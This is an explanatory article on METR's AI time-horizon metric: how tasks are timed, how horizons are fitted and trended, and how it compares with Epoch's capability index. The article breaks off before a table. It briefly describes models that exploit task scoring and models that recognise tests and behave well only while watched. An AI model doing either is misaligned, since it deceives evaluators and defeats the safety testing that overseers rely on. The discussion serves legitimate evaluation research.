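# What makes an AI capability metric extrapolable over time

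## The time-horizon metric and the four properties that let it be projected

An AI capability metric is a number that measures how well an AI system performs some kind of task. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers give to different systems. People use the scores to compare existing systems and to forecast future ones by extending the line of scores plotted against release dates. Almost any careful benchmark works for comparison, but few are extrapolable, meaning that their past values give grounds for projecting future ones. The best-known extrapolable metric is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the AI completes in half of its attempts.

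### Why a percentage projects badly

Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 40% to 60% in three successive years. A straight line through those points reaches 100% two years later and 120% the year after that, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% stays within the scale, but it predicts only that models will eventually answer every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models of very different ability can both score zero if the test is too hard for them, or both get full marks if it is too easy. The test separates models only when their scores fall between these extremes, and models now improve so fast that they soon pass through that range.

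Even in the middle of the score range, equal steps in the score need not mean equal gains in ability, because the number of points a model gains depends on how many questions are at the level it has just reached. If a third of the questions are about equally hard, a slight improvement can let a model answer all of them, while a much larger improvement afterwards adds only a few points. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if benchmark scores are only ordinal, they can rank models but not show how far apart they are. A ranking can't show whether progress is speeding up, because that depends on the distances between models.

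Once models score near the top of a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the new scale has no fixed relation to the old. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced the time horizon, also notes that benchmark builders often pick problems because current models fail them. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known question sets, were built this way. Low first scores on such tests are partly a result of how the problems were chosen. Over a decade, the results form a series of short, steep curves with no common unit.

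Ho and colleagues' remedy is to combine many benchmarks statistically into one scale of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe that the resulting index is broader but harder to interpret, since its units aren't defined by anything outside the benchmarks. METR instead uses an external unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

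### Building the time horizon

The construction starts with tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them, from three suites:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from 1 minute to 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia is near the bottom of the range. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run some thirty times faster takes about eight hours.
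- RE-Bench supplied 7 open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a length of eight hours.

METR wrote the SWAA questions because HCAST has no tasks short enough to measure models released before 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Next, people make timed attempts at the tasks, called human baselines. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same working environment as the AIs, and pays bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful baselines, which suits times that vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours, but its researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. In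 RE-Bench, people instead get eight hours to do as well as they can, and an AI succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent about that long.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times in the 2025 study, and six times according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results of its actions. Code scores the work, and every run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. The measurement does not use the time the AI takes.

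What comes out, for each AI, is a set of success rates that tend to fall as the human time rises. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the AI's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as t increases. The fit weights each task from a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, which reduces the influence of large families.

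The formula resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The usual version estimates both from the same answers, so adding a new test taker can change everyone's score. Kwa and colleagues fix each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, and estimate only the AI's parameters. A horizon measured in 2025 therefore doesn't change when a stronger model arrives in 2026, unless METR revises the tasks or the method. Nguyen and Fithian treat this use of an external scale as the central idea of the metric. They also define the horizon at probability q without assuming the logistic formula, as the human time at which the AI's success curve passes through q.

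### Other success levels, and a worked example

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Using natural logarithms, the formula implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives the length of task at which the AI succeeds with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so t is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

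For example, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. It gives the 80% horizon as 76 minutes after an adjustment for noise that raised it by 9%, so the unadjusted value is about 70 minutes. The ratio of 719 to 70 is 10.3, so 4^(1/β) = 10.3 and β = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6.

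With that slope, the curve predicts a success rate of about 98% on one-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 20% horizon would be about 120 hours, but this extrapolates beyond the data, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, which METR found is partly because a few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the fit.

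### From horizons to a trend

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a line by ordinary regression. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows by a constant factor over equal periods, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the horizon estimates don't use release dates. The method therefore doesn't guarantee exponential growth, so that growth is an empirical finding.

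Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the newest, which is nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success level made little difference to the rate. o3 lay above the fitted line, and Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that growth had sped up since 2024, which researchers have examined in later estimates.

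To test whether the trend held only for tidy tasks, the researchers scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of a given length, AIs did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. This is decent evidence that the rate of improvement doesn't depend on messiness, at least within this collection, where even the messy tasks are scored automatically.

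Extending the line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The arithmetic explains why METR trusts its trend more than any single point on it. The waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings short of a month, which at 218 days each makes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by one doubling, about 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would grow by 4.8 years. Errors that change every model's horizon by the same factor therefore have little effect on the projected date. Many of the errors are of this kind, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans seems to have a similar effect. *Robustness check of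 METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. An AI that succeeds at such a task usually finishes several times faster than the human. Combining short tasks does not make a longer one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

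The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person roughly indicates how difficult it is for a model, and the curve describes the collection of tasks better than it describes any single task.

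A horizon also depends on the kind of work and who does it. METR uses times from people who start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows it would often be much faster. In a note published nine months after the study, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also warned in the note against giving an AI every task below its horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

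Finally, the number is imprecise, especially for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, but she still did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

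### The four properties

Four properties make it possible to project the time horizon:

1. Its unit is anchored to human time, a quantity that exists apart from the AIs and keeps its meaning when the models or the tasks change.
2. It has headroom, meaning that the collection includes tasks well beyond the best current model, on which a better one can show its advantage.
3. Its success curve is smooth: an AI's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so there is a 50% crossing to find and a few hundred tasks are enough to find it.
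4. It has a fitted doubling time, because the horizons of successive models lie close enough to a straight line on a logarithmic scale for one rate, with a stated error, to describe their growth.

METR could build the anchor and the headroom into its tasks, but it could not guarantee the smooth curve or the steady doubling, and either may be missing elsewhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours. METR writes that the reason for this result is unknown.

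Headroom does not last either. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

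### Situational awareness as a candidate

Forecasters would like a similar curve for situational awareness, a quite different ability. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. For example, a model has some situational awareness if it knows that it is a language model, knows which tools it can use, and plans accordingly. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use.

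Agents gain some of this ability as they become more useful in general. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer agents did far better than older ones on tasks that require agents to be aware of their own limitations, although even the best still tended to guess how software worked before reading the manual provided.

Tracking models' ability to recognise tests over time is useful mainly for safety testing. Developers decide whether to release a model partly by watching how it behaves in tests, and that evidence is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, so its good behaviour would not rule out bad behaviour later. More realistic tests, and methods that work even when the model knows it is being tested, take time to develop. A developer who knew that models would probably recognise a given kind of test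 in eighteen months could start on its replacement now. Most existing measures are percentages or rates that can show that this year's model recognises more tests than last year's, but not when models will recognise a given kind of test.

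## Measurement theory: when equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in ability

When we draw a trend line, we treat equal distances on the vertical axis as equal amounts of progress. Measurement theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed mainly for tests of people, explains when this is justified.

### Three kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing anything. Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) notes in explaining the scheme, so a conclusion about length should hold in both. Three of Stevens's types matter for trends. (A fourth, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on players' shirts.)

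| Scale | Permitted changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Order, and ratios between differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these, and ratios between values | Length, temperature in kelvin |

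A later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, gives raw test scores as an example of an ordinal scale. It lists standard scores, which express a result relative to a group's average and spread, as interval, but with a question mark.

Suppose that a company releases one model a year, and that each scores one point higher than the last on scale A. Scales B and C rank the models in exactly the same order:

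| Year | Scale A: x | Scale B: 2^x | Scale C: 100 − 100/2^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 96.9 |

The same progress is steady on scale A, exponential on scale B and nearly over on scale C. If the scores are only ordinal, we have no reason to prefer one of these descriptions to the others.

An interval scale permits only rescalings that multiply every yearly gain by the same constant, so a straight line stays straight, and a gain twice as large as another stays twice as large. Any claim that progress is speeding up therefore needs at least an interval scale. A doubling time needs a ratio scale. The scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 double every year, but an interval scale also lets us add 10 to each, and the resulting 11, 12, 14 and 18 do not double.

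The logarithm of a ratio scale is an interval scale, because changing the unit only adds a constant to every logarithm. METR's trend line, for example, has the same slope whether the horizons are in minutes or in hours.

### Equal intervals from the odds of success

Test designers use probabilities of success to check whether two abilities are equal, because abilities can't be laid side by side as lengths can.

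The Bradley–Terry model, which describes contests, gives each player a strength s. Player i beats player j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j), so the odds of winning are s_i/s_j, and a player who becomes twice as strong has twice the odds against every opponent. If θ is the natural logarithm of strength, then:

log-odds that i beats j = θ_i − θ_j

One more unit of θ therefore adds one unit of log-odds against every opponent, strong or weak. Chess Elo ratings are the same scores in a different unit, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

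The statistician Georg Rasch's model of testing has the same form, with a question in place of the opponent. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. On any question, two people's log-odds differ by θ_1 − θ_2, because b cancels out. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and in *On Specific Objectivity* he traces it to his work on measuring reading ability.

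Equal gains in log-odds look unequal as percentages. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 1. Its chance of success goes from 88% to 95% on an easy question (b = −2), from 50% to 73% on a medium one (b = 0), and from 12% to 27% on a hard one (b = 2). The gains are 7, 23 and 15 percentage points, but each is one unit of log-odds.

These intervals are equal in log-odds, but not necessarily in ability. Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings make identical predictions, yet a player who gains 100 Elo points every year has a Bradley–Terry strength that grows exponentially, by a factor of 1.8 a year. We can't tell from game results which scale measures the player's "real" ability.

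### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main rival to the time horizon as a long-run measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who extended Rasch's model and applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all three sets of numbers together, without using release dates, to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

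It also doesn't fix the zero or the unit. Predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we divide them all by a constant and multiply the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

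Unlike Rasch's model, the ECI needs a slope for each benchmark, because the same gain in capability affects benchmarks differently. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which are gains of 0.8 and 2.1 in log-odds. A ten-point gain in ECI therefore has no fixed size in log-odds, so the ECI lacks the property that gave Rasch's unit its meaning.

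Ratios between gains are still the same on every benchmark. If model Z's lead over model Y in log-odds is twice Y's lead over model X on one benchmark, the equation makes it twice as large on all of them. But the equal intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from shifting and stretching.

The intervals on an ability scale depend on the curve used to relate ability to scores. On a logistic curve, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are both gains of about one unit of ability. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first gain is more than three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found that they fitted the scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the cut-off line.

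In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis observes that chess had enough data to choose between a normal and a logistic curve. Weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted, so the logistic curve replaced it. AI scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for such a test. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve affects the details more than the overall picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But rank is a poor measure of progress, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the top rank by a hundred places.

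#### What the index gains and loses without an outside unit

The ECI of the best models rises in a roughly straight line. According to Epoch AI, it has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from data going back to December 2021, was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

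Not using an outside unit has practical advantages. No one has to pay people to attempt the tasks, and the index covers many kinds of work, including mathematics and interpreting images. It also has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark once enough models have taken it.

The drawback is that a score means nothing by itself. A horizon of 40 hours describes tasks that take a person a working week, but an ECI of 170 has no comparable description. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless. It says the scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but people's impressions don't clearly support this. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1 unit, although the earlier step impressed many people more. They suggest that the many releases between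 GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that the data on early models are too sparse. Lewis argues that the step sizes come from the statistical model's assumptions and were never likely to match people's impressions.

Without an outside unit, it is also harder to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. Benchmark builders aim for tests that distinguish the current best models. If newer benchmarks are more sensitive to small differences in ability, only the assumption of a common curve prevents that change from looking like faster progress. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024.

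To give their capability scores a meaning, Ho and colleagues converted them into time horizons. The best fit was h = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where h is the time horizon in minutes and C is the capability score, with an R² of 0.85. Their trend of 0.55 units a year then corresponds to time horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. The linear trend in the ECI and the exponential trend in time horizons are therefore largely the same trend on different scales.

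### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The ECI assumes that capability is a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses psychometricians of making the same assumption about human abilities while hardly noticing it. Some people can have more of an attribute than others without there being any fact about how much more. Michell argues that users of item response models have not seriously tested the assumption either. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* cites Michell's 2002 conclusion that no area of traditional psychometrics yet had evidence that its attributes were quantitative.

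A theory called additive conjoint measurement provides a test. It uses a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and success rates in the cells. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the order of the success rates must follow certain rules, whatever curve connects that difference to the success rate. One of the simplest rules is that if one question is harder than another for one model, it must be harder for all of them.

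Epoch AI's estimates for WeirdML and ARC-AGI break this rule. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140 but easier for a model with an ECI of 150. Respacing the scale can't remove this reversal, so the data don't have the additive structure that could have justified equal intervals without an assumed curve.

Defenders of item response theory reply that its models use probabilities because real answers contain error, and that researchers routinely check how well the models fit. Whether a good fit is enough is still disputed. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* acknowledges that fitting Rasch's model does not automatically establish an additive structure. It argues that the model could do so in principle, depending on what one accepts as an empirical relation, and describes this as an unsettled philosophical question.

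Lewis also reports a paradox that Michell raised. A Rasch scale derives the distances between models from irregularity in their answers. If every question had a perfectly sharp threshold, with all models above it succeeding and all models below it failing, the answers would rank the models but give no information about the distances between them. Lewis tentatively answers that a gradual curve carries more information than a sharp threshold, provided that the variation reflects ability and not just noise.

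The time horizon avoids this paradox because it measures the distance between models by how long tasks take humans. If one model completed every task that takes humans up to two hours and none that take longer, and another had the same pattern with a four-hour limit, the second would be exactly one doubling ahead.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no good axis

Lewis's August 2026 essay applies these doubts to every common measure of AI progress, including the time horizon. Its central argument is about two steps, one from the measurement to the thing measured and one from that thing to what people care about. A loose positive correlation at each step is enough to tell which of two models is better, but both steps have to be almost exact to tell how much better it is.

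Human time can be a ratio scale without AI ability being proportional to it. The same is true of sprinting speed and football ability. Speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better on average, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

Lewis's main example compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis finds these conclusions absurd.

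The example doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 alone, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in its whole earlier history. This matters because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. Measured by 80% horizons, its gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined.

The same step looks ordinary on other scales. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. In Epoch AI's data, the step is 5 points, from 150 to 155, compared with 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. So the example is a good argument against treating minutes as units of ability, but not against using a scale of doublings.

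Lewis goes on to suggest why the horizon grows exponentially. Perhaps the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

log t = d − a

Here t is the time a person takes, d is the task's difficulty and a is the person's ability. An adult recalls a multiplication table somewhat faster than a child works it out. The same adult might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as able.

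Now suppose that an AI of ability θ completes half of the tasks whose difficulty is d = θ. Its horizon is the time that people need for those tasks, so:

log h = θ − a

If ability θ rises by the same amount every year, the horizon h doubles at regular intervals. Exponential growth in the horizon would then reflect steady growth in ability, and the exponential shape would come from how the time people take on a task varies with its difficulty.

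Research on human response times gives this idea some support. Different people's times on the same task typically vary by multiples, and a common statistical model makes the logarithm of time depend on difficulty minus ability. Lewis also mentions that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired baseliners on tasks from METR's code, although their familiarity with the code could explain this just as well as greater ability.

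If the formula is right, a task's length is defined only relative to people of a given ability. Timing more able people would shorten every horizon by the same factor, so this matters less for the trend than for the individual horizons. Lewis makes this point too, and presents the formula as a matter of interpretation, since one could equally hold that time is the real measure of ability and that human abilities differ by orders of magnitude.

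### What a forecast of human time needs

One could reply to Lewis that forecasters don't need a scale of ability. METR projected that by about mid-2029 AIs would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people a month. Anyone with suitable tasks and enough human baselines could check this in 2029 without deciding how much abler the models had become. The forecast only needs a stable relation between time horizons and dates. To be useful, it also needs a stable relation between time horizons and outcomes people care about.

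Relabelling a metric's axis doesn't change the forecast of when it will reach a given level. Suppose that time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours appear at equal intervals. The pattern suggests 16 hours next. On a base-2 logarithmic axis, the same values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which suggests 4, and that also stands for 16 hours. A straight line fitted to the hours themselves would give a different forecast, but it fits the four horizons badly. The past data can therefore help to choose the curve, even if nobody knows which axis shows true ability.

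Lewis accepts that people may extrapolate a trend in its own terms, but calls it "a bit too convenient" to put off the question of what the trend means. People care about a one-month horizon on METR's tasks because they suppose that an AI at that level could replace much skilled work. The trend's good fit to past release dates is not evidence that it could.

The horizon seems only loosely linked to outcomes so far. It rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while in METR's studies AI went from making software developers 20% slower to making them 20% faster. Lewis says this comparison needs many caveats. He also thinks that coding agents have already transformed software engineering, yet the horizon stayed on its trend throughout. A forecast of when AIs will reach a given horizon is therefore better supported than a forecast of what will happen when they do.

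Lewis prefers economic indicators such as revenue and employment because they are closer to what people care about. Revenue is measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero and a familiar unit, so it is meaningful to speak of its doubling time, but the doubling may not continue. In a comment on the essay, one reader calculated that Anthropic's revenue, if its growth continued, would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years, a projection few people would rely on.

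### A ratio scale of time, not of ability

The horizon is measured in human time, which is a ratio scale, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be twice another's. The logarithm of the horizon is an interval scale, on which every doubling is an equal step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this logarithm, so it treats a constant doubling time as steady progress and only a shorter one as acceleration.

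Equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon also multiply the odds of success by roughly the same factor. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and β is its slope. If every model had the same slope, doubling the horizon would multiply the odds by 2^β on every task, just as a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item in Rasch's model. Lewis notes that the models' slopes are similar enough for a single shared slope to work nearly as well as separate ones. They do differ, however, so a doubling multiplies the odds by 2 when β is 1 but by only about 1.5 when β is 0.6, the slope of Opus 4.6.

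When slopes differ that much, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the success rate used. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon (12 hours) but a shorter 80% horizon (a little over one hour).

The two measures therefore support different claims about a newer model and an older one:

| Claim | Time horizon | ECI |
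|---|---|---|
| The newer model is better | Yes, on tasks like METR's and at a stated success rate | Yes, on the benchmarks taken together |
| The newer model's value is twice the older one's | Yes, in human time | No, because the zero is arbitrary |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Yes, in doublings per year | Only if all benchmarks share the assumed curve |
| The newer model is twice as able | No | No |

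The time horizon is a true interval scale for the logarithm of human time and an approximate one for the odds of success on METR's tasks. It would be an interval scale for ability only if something like Lewis's formula were true, and most of the evidence for such a formula comes from studies of how long people take.

Ability may still be more than an ordering. Lewis grants that people can compare some gaps between things as well as rank them. For example, the gap in how democratic countries are is much larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland. Similarly, ability is surely closer to being linear in ECI than in the 250th power of ECI. Such judgements can rule out absurd scales, but they are too coarse to show whether ability grew faster in 2026 than in 2025.

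## Timing people on tasks: how accurate the anchor is and where it runs out

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR gets most of these times by paying people to do the tasks, and it estimates the rest. It has measured errors in both methods. For the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, METR relies mainly on estimates.

### How METR sets a task's length

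METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It generally gives them the same instructions as the AIs and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It designs the tasks to be self-contained, so neither people nor AIs need to know the project beforehand.

For their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and just over half (286) succeeded. On the SWAA questions, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. Because SWAA questions take only seconds, the 558 longer attempts account for almost all of the study's 2,529 hours, at about four and a half hours each.

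METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, it probably takes that person more than six hours. Survival analysis can combine such lower limits with the times of completed attempts, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. METR accepts that this would raise its estimates of task length. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and found that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

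Ignoring failures also affects whose times count. If only a quarter of the people who try a hard task finish it, the recorded length is based only on their times, while on an easy task nearly everyone's time counts. The times for hard tasks may therefore come from more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler says that having more skilled people on harder tasks could change the doubling time, but could not test for this without more data from METR.

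The geometric mean gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs nine, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is five. With METR's data, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. METR says that such conventions could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that it is important to apply them consistently. A convention that makes every task 25% longer does not change the growth rate.

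Some tasks have no successful human attempt, because everyone who tried failed or because nobody tried. For these, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also uses the times people took while checking that a task worked properly.

### How far off the times are

In 2026, METR measured the errors in its task lengths using tasks that several people had finished. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and found that the natural logarithm of this factor had a standard deviation of 0.78. If the logarithm is normally distributed, about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about 2.7 of the true length (e^(1.28 × 0.78)).

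METR measured the errors in its time estimates using tasks that people finished after it had estimated them. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural log units, which puts about 80% of estimates within a factor of four of the time people took.

If METR lists a task as two hours long because one person finished it in that time, its true length could easily be 40 minutes or six hours. More attempts reduce the error, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of their number. With four successful attempts, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases. By the same arithmetic, an estimate is only about half as informative as one successful attempt. The estimates for the hardest tasks may be even less accurate, since METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody finished.

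Errors in task lengths affect the horizons even if they are random. Many of the tasks that METR lists as longest are probably there because METR overestimated them. A model that completes a task listed as 16 hours long, when the true length is eight, gets credit for more than it did. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. But 80% horizons are more sensitive to long tasks that METR has listed as short. When a model fails at such a task, it seems to have failed at something easy, and its 80% horizon falls.

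In one of two attempts to estimate the size of these effects, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so their long horizons don't come only from a few badly overestimated tasks.

The other method, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), estimates what the horizons would be if the task lengths contained no error. METR added more random error to the task lengths and recalculated the horizons, 200 times for each amount of added error. It then extended the relation between error and horizon back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes (36%) and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. For models before Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon hardly changed.

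METR puts little trust in the exact figures. When it added about as much error as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and a 60% reduction. Even so, the choice of tasks probably matters more than errors in task length. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%.

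### Random errors and errors confined to long tasks

Random errors in task times distort the long-run trend much less than they distort individual horizons. METR's task lengths span a range of about 10,000 to 1, so a threefold or fourfold error is small by comparison, and random errors in different tasks partly cancel out. When METR added random errors to the baseline times, its results hardly changed. METR also says the trend's slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

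An error that affects only long tasks, and always in the same direction, is more serious. Suppose METR has overestimated how long people take on long tasks, so that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is half the published 320 minutes, while the horizons of earlier models are correct. The table shows how this would change the doubling time, calculated from only the first and last model in each period.

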